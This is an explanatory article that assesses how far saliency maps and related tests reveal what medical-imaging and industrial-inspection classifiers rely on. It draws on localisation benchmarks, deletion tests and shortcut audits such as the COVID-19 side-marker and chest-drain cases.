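Experiments with radiologists and inspectors are slow, and most cover no more than a few hundred images. A computer can score thousands of saliency maps without anyone having to make a decision. These tests have found that maps often miss the place an expert marks, especially when the diseased area is small. The tests are less useful for establishing whether the classifier used that place, and maps that do well on one test can do badly on another.

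### Comparing a map with an expert's outline

A localisation test needs images on which an expert has outlined the disease or defect. One measure is the overlap, or intersection over union (IoU). The computer keeps only the map values above some cut-off, which leaves a plain shape $M$, and compares it with the expert's outline $E$:

$$\text{IoU}=\frac{\text{area in both } M \text{ and } E}{\text{area in at least one of them}}$$

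An IoU of 1 means a perfect match and 0 means no overlap. The hit rate, also called the pointing game, is less strict. It is the share of images in which the map's highest value lies inside the outline.

Take a map with 16 values and a cut-off of 0.5:

$$\begin{pmatrix}0&0.1&0.1&0\\0.2&0.9&0.7&0.1\\0.1&0.8&0.6&0\\0&0.1&0&0\end{pmatrix}$$

The shape consists of the four middle squares. If the expert's outline covers only the square with 0.9, the IoU is 1/4 and the map scores a hit. If the outline covers the other three, the IoU is 3/4 but the map misses. Across two such images, the average IoU is 0.5 and the hit rate is 50%. Both measures assume that the outline contains the evidence a sound model would use.

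*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) tested seven saliency methods on ten chest X-ray findings in the CheXpert collection. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines, and three others outlined the same findings to provide a human benchmark. All seven methods did significantly worse than the benchmark. Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121 was generally the best, but its average IoU was about 24% below the benchmark and its hit rate about 29% below. For lung lesions, the gaps were 76% and 66%.

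Grad-CAM did worst on small findings and complicated shapes. In the team's regressions, IoU was about 0.57 higher for the largest examples of a finding than for the smallest, and about 0.43 lower for the most elongated than for the least elongated. The coarse grid behind a Grad-CAM map probably explains much of this. For instance, the classifier was excellent at recognising tubes, pacemakers and other devices, but the map's highest point landed on the device only 36% of the time.

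The radiologists' outlines did not always match the reference outlines well either. For consolidation, in which fluid or other material fills part of the lung, Grad-CAM's IoU was more than double theirs, perhaps because consolidation has no sharp edge. Grad-CAM's hit rate was not significantly higher than the radiologists' for any finding.

Overlap also tended to be higher when the network was more confident, which could make maps least useful when a doctor is most in doubt. But that analysis included false alarms, where overlap is zero by definition. Among X-rays that did show the finding, hits became more common as confidence rose for only four of the ten findings.

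Recent results are no better. On 520 CheXpert findings, Chapagai and colleagues report a hit rate of 88.8% for radiologists, 57.5% for Grad-CAM on a DenseNet-121, and 38.1% for Grad-CAM on a vision transformer. The networks came from a different hospital, but that can't fully explain their low hit rates, because the DenseNet-121 reached only 48.7% on annotated X-rays from its own hospital. On X-rays from Vietnam, it reached 32.7%.

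The DenseNet-121 had a hit rate of 96.4% on enlarged hearts at its own hospital. However, the heart is large and lies in nearly the same place in every patient. A dot in the same spot on every X-ray would also hit most enlarged hearts, so this score is weak evidence of the map's quality.

### The right place and the wrong answer

Vision-language models, which answer questions about an image in words, have the same problem. *XBench* (2025) measured how well these models locate findings on chest X-rays. The average hit rate was 7% for CLIP, a general-purpose model, and 31% for MAVL, a medical one. MAVL's hit rate was 53% for enlarged hearts but only 8% for nodules. Models that were better at recognising disease were generally better at locating it too.

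However, a model can give a wrong answer even when its map marks the right place. In July 2026, the company Harrison.ai published results for its radiology model, which is not cleared for clinical use. In *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report*, Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues (2026) counted a hit when the region the model attended to fell within the expert's box.

| | Correct answers | Hit rate |
|---|---|---|
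| Chest X-rays | 61.2% | 90.2% |
| X-rays of bones, with fractures marked | 90.2% | 78.7% |

On the chest X-rays, 38.8% of the answers were wrong, but only 9.8% of the maps marked the wrong place. Even if every misplaced map came with a wrong answer, 29.0% of the cases, or about three-quarters of the wrong answers, would still have had a map in the right place. By the same reasoning, at least 11.5% of the bone X-ray cases combined a correct answer with a misplaced map.

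Mall and colleagues compare the chest X-ray errors to those of a radiologist who looks at the right spot but misinterprets it. In their extreme example, an artificial X-ray of a chest with an apple in it, the model labeled the apple a breast prosthesis. The map was brightest on the apple, so a doctor who checked only whether it marked something real would have found nothing wrong.

The team takes the high hit rate on chest X-rays as evidence that the model bases its answers on the image. That may be true, but the maps also depend on the question. A map that always marked the usual site of the disease named in the question could score well without showing what led to the answer. To rule this out, the team would need to compare the model's maps with maps that always mark the usual site.

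### Scrambling and retraining the network

A randomisation test erases what the network has learned by replacing its trained weights with random numbers. If the map hardly changes, it can't have shown much about the trained network. A repeatability test trains the same kind of network twice from different random starting points and compares the two maps of each image. Treating differences between the maps as a fault assumes that equally accurate networks use the same evidence, which they may not.

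*Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging* (Arun, Gaw and colleagues, 2020; published in a journal in 2021) applied both tests to eight methods on X-rays with pneumothorax or pneumonia. Seven of the methods were described earlier or are combinations of those. The eighth, XRAI, builds its map from whole regions of the image instead of single pixels.

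The team also compared the maps' localisation with that of a very simple baseline. They averaged all the experts' outlines from earlier patients into one mask and used it for every new patient, regardless of what the X-ray showed. The score is the area under the precision-recall curve, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the most strongly marked pixels fall inside the outline.

A method passed the randomisation test if its maps from the trained and the scrambled network differed at least as much as maps of two different X-rays do. It passed the repeatability test if the two networks' maps had a structural similarity above 0.5. A reproducibility test applied the same comparison to two network designs, InceptionV3 and DenseNet-121. The table shows for which disease each method passed.

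| Method | Better than the average mask | Randomisation | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
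| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

Only XRAI scored higher than the average mask, with 0.224 against 0.142 for pneumothorax and 0.519 against 0.465 for pneumonia. But it failed the randomisation test for both conditions, possibly because it follows the outlines of structures in the X-ray, which stay the same when the network changes. For pneumonia, SmoothGrad maps from the scrambled network matched the experts' boxes better than those from the trained network.

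Passing the randomisation test shows only that a method's maps change when the whole network is randomised. The maps can still fail to show the difference between two trained networks. Guided backpropagation passed the test for both diseases, but in the experiments by Sun and colleagues it scored about the same whether or not the model relied on a planted shortcut.

Some of the failures in the table are weaker evidence against the maps than they appear. Grad-CAM scored below the average mask for pneumothorax, but the difference was not statistically significant. Arun and colleagues also point out that a network may rely on a chest tube, much of which can lie outside the outline, so a map that accurately shows what the network used could still lose points.

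The team also compared the saliency maps with maps from networks that had learned from experts' outlines. For pneumothorax, these networks scored 0.404 on localisation, well above XRAI's 0.224, and maps from two separately trained copies had a similarity of 0.976. Arun and colleagues therefore recommend such networks when the aim is to show where the disease is. This is sound advice, but the agreement between the copies is hard for saliency maps to match, because both copies had learned to reproduce the same outlines, whereas two classifiers can reach the same label from different evidence.

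### Removing the marked pixels

A deletion test comes closer to measuring faithfulness because it checks whether the marked pixels affect the classifier's output. The computer removes pixels from the image, starting with the most strongly marked, and records the class score after each step. Suppose the score starts at 0.9 and falls to 0.3, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1 as each quarter of the pixels is removed. The average height of the score curve is 0.25. If another map of the same image gives 0.8, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the average is 0.55. The first map is more faithful by this test because removing the pixels it marked most strongly lowered the score faster. An insertion test adds pixels to an empty image instead, so a higher average is better.

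Jia, Zhao and Li (2026), in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*, applied these tests to four classifiers of images of semiconductor wafers, the silicon discs on which factories make computer chips. Each small image shows which chips on a wafer are faulty, and the classifiers sorted the images into nine classes, such as a ring, a scratch or no pattern. Two of the classifiers, ResNet18 with an attention module and DenseNet-121, were convolutional networks. The other two, Swin-Tiny and ViT-Tiny, were transformers. Swin-Tiny keeps a grid of feature maps much like a convolutional network's, while ViT-Tiny relates all patches of the image to one another directly.

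The team used Grad-CAM on the first three. For ViT-Tiny, it used Attention Rollout, which combines the attention weights from all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the summary that the network classifies. It also tested every network with RISE, which hides random parts of the image 4,000 times and marks the parts that tend to be visible when the score is high. RISE doesn't require access to the network's internals.

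| Average score during deletion (lower is better) | ResNet18 | DenseNet-121 | Swin-Tiny | ViT-Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM, or Attention Rollout for ViT-Tiny | 0.486 | 0.544 | 0.440 | 0.221 |
| Pixels in random order | 0.498 | 0.508 | 0.475 | 0.480 |
| RISE | 0.091 | 0.130 | 0.096 | 0.093 |
| Grad-CAM or Attention Rollout, with blurring instead of removal | 0.559 | 0.681 | 0.700 | 0.693 |

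These figures come from one trained copy of each network and 198 wafers. Over three trained copies of each network, the value in the first row averaged 0.211 for ViT-Tiny and between 0.432 and 0.525 for the others. ViT-Tiny had the most faithful maps although it was the least accurate classifier, with a balanced accuracy of 79.9%, against 90.1% for both convolutional networks.

Jia and colleagues conclude that faithfulness depends on how well the method fits the network's architecture. Attention Rollout uses the weights that carry information through a transformer, whereas Grad-CAM reconstructs importance indirectly from gradients. Their best evidence comes from ViT-Tiny, where replacing Attention Rollout with Grad-CAM raised the deletion score to 0.492, about as bad as random order. The network and its patches were the same, so the difference must come from the method.

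The rest of the table limits that conclusion. RISE ignores the architecture and still did best by far, so a method needn't closely fit the architecture to score well. (RISE has an advantage, though, because it makes its maps by hiding parts of the image, much as the deletion test does.) When the team blurred the marked pixels instead of setting them to zero, ViT-Tiny went from best to nearly worst. Jia and colleagues suggest that blurring a small cluster of faulty chips can leave enough of it for the classifier to recognise. Zero also suits wafer images because it is the background value. The team therefore treats faithfulness as a property of the network, the method and the way pixels are removed, taken together.

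For a factory, the comparison with random order may matter more than the ranking. The Grad-CAM maps of the two convolutional networks identified important pixels no better than chance. The ResNet18 maps showed almost the same blob in the upper left of every wafer, whatever the defect. An engineer who saw only one map, for a wafer with a defect in that corner, might find it convincing, but comparing several wafers would reveal the problem. The images were only 64 pixels wide, so these networks' last feature maps were very coarse, and Grad-CAM may do better on larger images.

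The team also tried the networks on MVTec AD, a set of photographs of objects and materials such as transistors, metal nuts and leather, with every defect outlined. ViT-Tiny's maps had the highest overlap with the defects (an IoU of 0.244) but the worst deletion score (0.770). ResNet18's had an IoU of only 0.133 but the best deletion score (0.413). RISE did badly on three of the four networks, with deletion scores between 0.709 and 0.938. The team calls this part exploratory, since it used one trained copy of each network and ViT-Tiny was again the least accurate. Deletion scores are also harder to compare between networks because some networks' scores fall faster than others', whichever pixels are removed.

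Removing pixels from any kind of image produces a picture unlike anything in the training data, so the classifier's score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because evidence is missing. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026), a study of breast MRI scans, adds that a fair comparison must separate maps made for one class from maps that are the same for every class. Attention Rollout produces the second kind. For an X-ray showing both an enlarged heart and a pneumothorax, it would give the same map for both findings, but a deletion test would track the score for only one.

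### When the map misses the lesion

Suppose a map marks the shoulder when the tumour is in the lung. The model may have relied on something in the shoulder, in which case the map has exposed a bad model. Or the model may have used the tumour, and the map is wrong. The model and the map may also both be bad. Saporta and colleagues conclude that localisation scores don't show which of these is true. They worry most that someone will reject a good model because of a bad map.

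One misplaced map is weak evidence that a model relies on a shortcut. Suppose the DenseNet-121 tested by Chapagai and colleagues was sound, so that a sound model's maps miss 42.5% of the time, and that the maps of a model with a shortcut would miss 85% of the time. A miss is then twice as likely from the model with the shortcut, so a radiologist who had put the chance of a shortcut at 10% should raise it to only about 18% after seeing one.

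A map that marks the tumour doesn't show what the model relied on either. The model may have used the tumour together with other evidence, or the map may highlight anything that looks unusual. *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains* (2026) describes a well-known set of brain scans in which information outside the tumour is enough to predict the tumour's type. A model trained on these scans could have used that information even if its map is centred on the tumour.

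Saliency maps can become better at locating abnormalities while becoming less faithful to the classifier. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* (2026) covered each cell of a 16 by 16 grid in turn, recorded how much the class score changed, and compared these changes with saliency maps for 984 boxes drawn by radiologists. One mapping method improved the maps' agreement with the boxes when the test required only a loose overlap, but it reduced their agreement with the score changes in all three network designs and every training run.

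Researchers can also test the model without a map. *CheXthought* (2026) blacked out the part of the X-ray that showed the finding and counted how often a model still reported it. One of its models still reported the finding in only 6% of cases. This low rate is hard to interpret, because a large black patch might change the answer for other reasons. A high rate would have been a clear sign that the model was using something else.

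### What a good localisation score can establish

The best argument for localisation scores is that most of these classifiers learned only from labels that didn't show where the disease was. A nodule can appear almost anywhere in the lungs, so if the maps mark nodules in many patients far more often than chance, the most likely explanation is that the network responds to nodules. The argument is weaker for an enlarged heart, because guessing the same place for every patient scores well. It also requires a saliency method that passes the randomisation test.

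*Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tests this argument more rigorously by checking whether maps overlap the radiologist's box more than they overlap moved or resized boxes. It also compares the maps with radiologists' outlines and covers patches of the image to see whether the marked patches affect the output. The classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed all three tests, while every vision-language model failed at least one. But passing did not require close agreement. *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs* cites earlier correlations of only 0.209 and 0.170 between gradient-weighted maps from two ordinary classifiers and the effects of covering each patch.

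Where a model's attention falls may also partly indicate whether its answer is stable. *PSF-Med* (2026) asked vision-language models the same question in different words. When a model changed its answer, 41% less of its attention fell on the region radiologists had marked than when its answer stayed the same. The paper calls this overlap between attention and the marked region an imperfect proxy, and a consistent answer can still be wrong.

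At best, the defence shows that a model responds to the disease in general. The model could also be using a shortcut, such as a chest drain beside a pneumothorax, and the defence doesn't show what determined the prediction for a particular patient.

*Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models* (2026) offers a partial solution. It uses an image-editing model to alter the region an expert has marked, and keeps only the X-rays where this test confirms that the model's answer depends on that region. If a map misses the region on one of these X-rays, the map is wrong. This tests saliency methods more fairly, but it excludes the X-rays on which the model relied on something else, which are the ones a hospital looking for shortcuts most needs to find.

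## Audits that looked for shortcuts in trained models

Some researchers have audited models that learned shortcuts from ordinary training data, where, unlike in studies that plant a shortcut, they didn't know in advance what a good saliency map should show. The maps helped in some of these audits, mostly by suggesting what to test. Researchers then confirmed the shortcuts by altering images, regrouping patients or testing the model at another hospital.

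### COVID-19 classifiers

In 2020, many teams announced networks that detected COVID-19 on chest X-rays almost perfectly. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, suspected that the training data explained these results. A typical dataset combined 408 X-rays of patients with COVID-19, taken from scientific papers and other online sources, with 112,120 X-rays of patients without it from a single American hospital. A network could therefore identify the patients with COVID-19 from any consistent difference between the sources, such as the lettering on the images.

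According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, the teams had generally published directions for building their networks but not the networks themselves. DeGrave and colleagues followed such directions to build hundreds of networks, so they audited typical reconstructions rather than the originals.

DeGrave and colleagues trained some networks on this collection and others on a second one from a single region of Spain, then tested each kind on both. They measured how often a network gave a higher score to an X-ray that showed COVID-19 than to one that didn't. Networks trained on one collection did so in 99.2% of pairs from that collection and 76% of pairs from the other. For networks trained on the other collection, the figures were 99.5% and 70%. Guessing would give 50%, so the networks lost roughly half of their advantage over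 guessing when tested on the collection they weren't trained on.

The team checked other explanations for the gap. Simpler networks did no better on unfamiliar X-rays. The gap also remained when the team counted an X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19 on it, so mild cases with clear lungs did not explain it.

The team computed saliency maps only after this, using a variant of integrated gradients that uses many reference X-rays in place of one black image. The maps sometimes marked the lungs, but they also often marked the letters that label the patient's left or right side, arrows, image edges, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. On one X-ray with COVID-19, the brightest areas were the bottom corners, and on another only the diaphragm stood out. The maps that marked the lungs suggest that the networks may also have used some genuine signs of disease,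 so an announcement by the university's Allen School (2021) goes too far in saying that the models ignored clinically significant signs.

A bright marker on a map doesn't prove reliance on it, as the false alarms on sound models showed. DeGrave and colleagues therefore edited the X-rays. They swapped the side markers between an X-ray with COVID-19 and one without, and in another X-ray they moved the shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in the positive images. The paper gives the network's outputs as log odds, which convert to these probabilities of COVID-19:

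| Edit | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| X-ray with COVID-19 receives the other X-ray's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| X-ray without COVID-19 receives the other X-ray's marker | 0.0001% | 49.8% |
| X-ray without COVID-19 has its shoulders moved up | 0.001% | 0.8% |

For comparison, the team made 1,000 similar edits with random patches of the same size. No random patch lowered the score of the positive X-ray as much as the marker did. On the two negative X-rays, the reported P-values imply that four of the 1,000 patches raised the score more than the marker or the shoulders did.

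The marker multiplied the predicted odds of COVID-19 on the negative X-ray by about a million. Yet none of these three edits moved the output across 50%, so a threshold there would have left every label unchanged. Adebayo and colleagues count changed labels, so they would not have called this reliance on the marker. The edits show that the marker and the shoulders affected the output, but these networks evidently combined several clues, and a hospital that covered the markers would have removed only one.

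To look for other shortcuts, the team trained a second kind of network to redraw X-rays without COVID-19 so that they resembled X-rays with it, and the reverse. This network increased or decreased the opacity of the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, but it also added or removed markers and changed the borders of the images. The classifiers usually gave the redrawn X-rays the opposite label, so the redrawing must have changed enough of the features they relied on. But because it changed the lungs and the borders together, this test can't show how much each contributed.

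Averaging all the X-rays from each source already showed differences in the markers and borders, so the team could have listed possible shortcuts without saliency maps. The maps did suggest which of these shortcuts the networks used. They also passed a small test of faithfulness, since they marked the shoulders only after the team had moved the shoulders to the corners of the images.

Testing a model at a new hospital can't replace an audit for shortcuts. DeGrave and colleagues found that both collections had the same difference in how patients were positioned, so a network that relied on this difference would have kept some of its accuracy on unfamiliar data.

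Another option is to audit the data before training a diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each respond to only one kind of shortcut, such as image sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate patients with COVID-19 from those without, the data contain that shortcut. The networks detected differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, but not in the three other COVID-19 collections tested, which medical professionals had compiled. A saliency map would hardly help here, because sharpness is a property of the whole image.

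### Recognising the hospital and the treatment

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 X-rays from three American institutions to test how well pneumonia classifiers work on X-rays from other hospitals. About a third of the X-rays from Mount Sinai in New York showed pneumonia, compared with about one in a hundred from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). A network that recognised the hospital could therefore do well without using any information from the lungs. The team calculated that, given one patient with pneumonia and one without, ranking them by hospital alone would put the patient with pneumonia first 86% of the time.

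A network trained to identify the hospital was correct on more than 99.9% of the X-rays from both hospitals. Its saliency maps for individual images highlighted a metal token that staff place near the patient to show left and right. But the average of the maps over many images showed that most parts of the image helped to identify the hospital, especially the corners. A radiologist who saw only a single map highlighting the token would have found a real clue but not learned how widespread the problem was.

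Zech and colleagues confirmed the shortcut by training the network on different mixes of patients. In some training sets, pneumonia was equally common at both hospitals, and in others it was ten times as common at one of them. Training on the uneven sets improved the network's results on new X-rays from the same two hospitals, but not on X-rays from the third institution, in Indiana. Since the sets differed only in how common pneumonia was at each hospital, the extra accuracy must have come from recognising the hospital.

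Researchers found the best-known shortcut for pneumothorax, the chest drain used to treat it, without using saliency maps. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (2020), Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues had a radiologist note which patients with a pneumothorax already had a chest drain. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the classifier scored 0.94 for patients with a drain and 0.77 for those without. This gap was not visible in its overall score of 0.87. Patients without a drain most need a diagnosis because they have not been treated yet.

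Splitting the results this way takes a day or two of an expert's time and a guess about which features matter. It doesn't prove that the network relied on the drain, because a pneumothorax that needs a drain may also be larger and easier to see. A more direct test would be to add or remove a drain in the image and compare the scores.

*Advancing human-centric AI for robust X-ray analysis through holistic self-supervised learning* (Moutakanni, Bojanowski and colleagues, 2024) describes a case in which a saliency map gave the first hint of a shortcut. The model correctly predicted a fracture, which was in a collarbone at the edge of the image, but the map highlighted the patient's neck brace. The team suggests that the model had learned to associate braces with fractures, which is plausible, but they did not test this further. In their separate localisation test, the point of highest attention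 matched the radiologists' box only 52.6% of the time on average, so the map could easily have missed the fracture even without a shortcut. Painting out the brace and running the model again would have shown whether the prediction depended on it.

### A prediction that no region explains

Saliency maps helped little in a much larger investigation. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging* (2022), Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues found that networks could predict patients' self-reported race from X-rays, CT scans and mammograms, which doctors can't do. On X-rays, the networks scored between 0.91 and 0.99 on the same scale from 0.5 to 1, including on images from hospitals that had supplied no training images.

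Most of the explanations the team tested did not account for the networks' ability to predict race. Body mass index alone predicted race barely better than chance (0.55), and the patients' diseases did only slightly better (0.61). Saliency maps highlighted no single part of the body, and the networks could still predict race from different regions. They could even do so after the team filtered out so much of the image that experts could no longer tell it was an X-ray.

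Because a network can predict race from an X-ray, a diagnostic network could use race as a shortcut, for instance if one group of patients had received a diagnosis more often in the training data. A saliency map of such a network might mark the lungs, as a radiologist would expect, while the network used a property of the lungs that no radiologist can see. To find the problem, an auditor would have to compare the network's errors between groups of patients, as with the pneumonia model that relied on age.

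### Anomaly detectors that reject the right part for the wrong reason

The best evidence from manufacturing comes from *The Clever Hans Effect in Anomaly Detection* (2020), in which Kauffmann and colleagues compared the parts of the image that several kinds of anomaly detector used with the locations of the defects. The detectors often recognised a defective product but drew much of their evidence from outside the defect. Kauffmann and colleagues call correct answers based on the wrong features "Clever Hans" effects, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading his questioners' body language. The main cause was the detectors' design rather than their training data, because the design kept them from picking out the relevant features even with plenty of images to learn from.

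Like the AI at Siemens, one simple defect detector compares new photographs with faultless products, but it calculates a score by squaring the difference at every pixel and adding up the results. Fine grain and camera noise therefore raise the score too. In a hypothetical example, grain adds 80 points to every photograph's score, a scratch adds 30, and the detector rejects anything above 100. It passes a faultless part, which scores 80, and correctly rejects a scratched one, which scores 110, although nearly three-quarters of that 110 comes from grain.

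An ordinary heatmap could easily hide this. If the grain adds 80 points spread over 4,000 small squares, each square gets 0.02 points. If the scratch adds 30 points spread over 30 squares, each gets a full point. The scratch is then the brightest thing on the map, and an inspector would reasonably conclude that the detector had relied on it. The map is faithful, but people look at the brightest place and don't add up the faint colour everywhere else.

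Now suppose the factory updates the software that shrinks its photographs, and the new version smooths away most of the grain, which then adds only 20 points. The scratched part scores 50 and passes. The scratch looks as clear as before, perhaps clearer, yet the detector misses it because it had depended on the grain to reach the threshold. (Lowering the threshold to 35 would repair this toy detector, but someone would have to notice the missed scratches first.)

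Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues describe this kind of failure in *Explainable AI reveals Clever Hans effects in unsupervised learning models* (2025), using the MVTec AD photographs. They broke down a detector's score by location in the image and by how fine or coarse the patterns were, and found that it relied heavily on the finest detail. The detector missed more defects when they changed how the images were resized, in a way that any factory might. Blurring the images slightly before the comparison made the detector less dependent on that detail.

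The explanation exposed the weakness here, but only after the team had designed one for the right question. Changing how the images were resized then confirmed the weakness by reducing accuracy. A factory can run this second kind of test without generating explanations, by photographing the same parts under different lighting or processing the pictures with different software, then counting how many of the classifier's predictions change.

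### Looking inside the model

Some recent audits examine which parts of the network respond to a suspicious feature, rather than which parts of the image mattered. Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026) examined a vision transformer with 144 attention heads in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*. Each head is a component that divides its attention among the 196 patches of an image. An even split would give each patch about 0.5%. On one X-ray with lettering in the top left corner, a single head gave 34.6% of its attention to one patch of the lettering.

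Muhumuza and Kalenzi then ran 200 chest X-rays through the network. They counted an X-ray as affected if the head's average attention to the top left corner was more than twice its average attention to the centre. They found that 123 of the 200 were affected, as were 158 of 200 X-rays from a second collection. Two other transformers had a head that behaved similarly.

To test whether the lettering was responsible, the pair first covered the corner with plain grey, but the grey square stood out and drew even more of the head's attention to the corner. They then filled the corner with a texture like the surrounding tissue. The head's attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 in the affected X-rays and stayed the same in the others. This is good evidence that the head responds to something about the lettering, probably its high contrast.

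It is much weaker evidence of a shortcut. The network was trained on everyday photographs and not for diagnosis, so the head can't have learned to associate lettering with disease. When Muhumuza and Kalenzi switched off the same head in a network that others had trained to diagnose chest X-rays, the label changed on 4.9% of the affected X-rays and 5.2% of the rest. Switching off two more heads roughly doubled both figures, but the effect was still not specific to the affected X-rays.

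Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that the network stores information about the lettering in many places, so removing a few heads can't erase it, and that testing a model's outputs can't find this kind of fault. Their results would look the same if the diagnostic network saw the lettering but didn't use it. They could have tested this by checking whether the diagnosis changed when they removed the lettering from the X-rays, but they measured only where the head's attention went. DeGrave and colleagues did measure the output, and their case against the network they studied is far stronger, although they had much less insight into how it worked.

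The chest-drain audit in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* connects the internal features to errors. The team trained a classifier on 576 X-rays that showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 that showed neither. They then broke the network's internal values down into 12,288 features and kept the 120 that best separated the two groups. The AI judge described earlier, Claude Opus 5.5, rated these 120 and gave 38 a high score. Those 38 included drains, but also heart-monitor leads, text at the top of the image and the edge of its lower border.

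To check this, the team tested the classifier on patients in whom the drain and the disease were not linked, with 25 patients for each of the four combinations of drain and disease. In its worst group, the classifier was right 33.3% of the time. The same kind of classifier trained on a balanced set of patients reached 56.0% in its worst group. The team then retrained the original classifier with a penalty for relying on the features the judge had picked out, and in its worst group it did at least as well as the one trained on balanced data. With 25 patients per group, the gap between 33.3% and 56.0% is about six people, so the exact figures are imprecise.

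This study is partly an audit and partly an experiment with a planted shortcut. The team chose training images in which the drain and the disease always went together, but didn't draw anything on the X-rays. The monitor leads and the borders are closer to the kind of shortcut an audit looks for. But a high score from the judge means only that a feature looks irrelevant to the disease, and the accuracy test covered just the drains.

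### Showing how the image would have to change

A saliency map that marks the heart doesn't show whether the network responded to the heart's size, its outline or a wire in front of it. A counterfactual image, which is a version of the same X-ray altered just enough to change the prediction, can show this because a viewer can compare the two X-rays and see what differs.

In *Gifsplanation via Latent Shift* (2021), Cohen, Brooks and colleagues make such images with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an X-ray into a short code and redraws it from the code. They calculate which changes to the code would raise or lower the classifier's score, apply them in small steps and redraw the X-ray each time. The redrawn X-rays form a short animation in which, for example, the heart grows as the score for an enlarged heart rises.

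The team also tested whether these animations help radiologists recognise errors. Two radiologists looked at 240 positive predictions, half of them false alarms, with either traditional maps or the animation. They rated their confidence in each prediction on a five-point scale. Their confidence in correct predictions was 0.15 points higher with the animation than with maps (P = 0.01). Their confidence in false alarms was also 0.04 points higher, but this difference could easily be chance.

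The animation helped the radiologists a little to accept correct predictions but didn't help them reject incorrect ones. The two effects differed by about a tenth of a point. Senoner and colleagues found a similar pattern with heatmaps on X-rays, where the benefit came from agreeing with correct predictions. When the model wrongly flags an enlarged heart, the animation presumably also shows the heart growing, so the radiologist still has to judge whether this patient's heart is too large.

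Counterfactual images have been more useful than saliency maps in audits. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues, in *Auditing the inference processes of medical-image classifiers* (2023), created pairs of images for five classifiers that distinguish melanoma from harmless skin lesions. Dermatologists described how the images in each pair differed. The classifiers responded to the lesion's pigment pattern, as dermatologists do, but also to the texture of the surrounding skin and the colour balance of the photograph. Colour balance affects every pixel, so its influence would have been hard to see in an ordinary saliency map.

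The physicians in this audit had to name the differences between two pictures, which is easier than deciding whether a prediction was right, and the pattern emerged from many pairs. However, the network that generates counterfactual images may be unable to draw some changes that matter to the classifier, and it may add others that don't affect its output. For this reason, DeGrave and colleagues also swapped the markers by hand in their earlier work on COVID-19.

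### An auditor's task and a radiologist's

An auditor judges the model and can look at maps for as many patients as the data allow, whereas a radiologist has one map and often only seconds to decide about one patient. In the earlier example, one map that missed the lesion raised the chance that the model used a shortcut from 10% to only 18%. If 17 of 20 maps from the same model miss the lesion, the chance rises above 99%.

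This calculation treats each map as separate evidence, which is wrong if the saliency method itself is faulty. An auditor who trusted the method would have taken the maps that showed nearly the same blob on every semiconductor wafer as overwhelming evidence of a shortcut. An auditor can detect such a fault by running the method on a scrambled network or a model known to be sound, but someone checking a single prediction cannot tell whether the method or the model is faulty.

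The larger difference is that an auditor can test a suspicion. If a saliency map highlights the side marker on an X-ray, DeGrave and colleagues can swap the marker, try 1,000 random patches for comparison, and test the network at another hospital. A radiologist who sees the same map can only accept or reject the prediction, and an inspector with ten seconds per circuit board is in the same position. Ordinary clinical and factory software probably doesn't let either of them rerun the model on an altered image.

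Auditors can also tolerate more errors from a saliency map than radiologists can. An auditor who follows a misleading map and tests a harmless feature loses an afternoon, but a patient may go without treatment if the map leads a radiologist to reject a correct prediction. A map that is right about a shortcut one time in five could therefore be useful in an audit but harmful in diagnosis.

Audits and tools for judging individual predictions can't replace each other. An audit can find that a model generally relies on chest drains, but it doesn't show whether a drain decided the prediction for a particular patient. Audit findings can still help radiologists with individual patients. If an audit shows that a model responds to drains, the hospital can tell its radiologists to distrust a negative result in a patient without one, and they can follow that advice without looking at a saliency map.

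### Audits that nobody publishes

Successful audits make better papers than unsuccessful ones. A team that computes maps for its model and sees nothing odd has little to write about, even if the model relies on a shortcut the maps didn't show. A team that spends weeks investigating a bright corner on its maps and finds that it made no difference has even less. Suppose 100 teams use maps to look for shortcuts, and the maps lead to a real one in 10 cases. If eight of those 10 teams publish, and nine of the other 90 do, maps will have worked in eight of the 17 published audits, or 47%, but in only 10% of all audits.

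The numbers are invented, but the bias is likely to run in that direction. DeGrave and colleagues also used data that they describe as close to the worst possible case, where a shortcut was almost certain to exist. Their success doesn't show how well maps work when a shortcut is weak, rare or absent. Moutakanni and colleagues selected the neck brace image from many, and nobody knows how many other odd-looking maps meant nothing.

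Some published studies report unhelpful maps. Gichoya and colleagues' maps explained little, but the models' ability to predict race was remarkable enough to publish on its own. The wafer study compared methods, so bad maps were a finding. Both studies were publishable whatever their maps showed, which makes them a fairer sample than audits that exist because a map revealed something.

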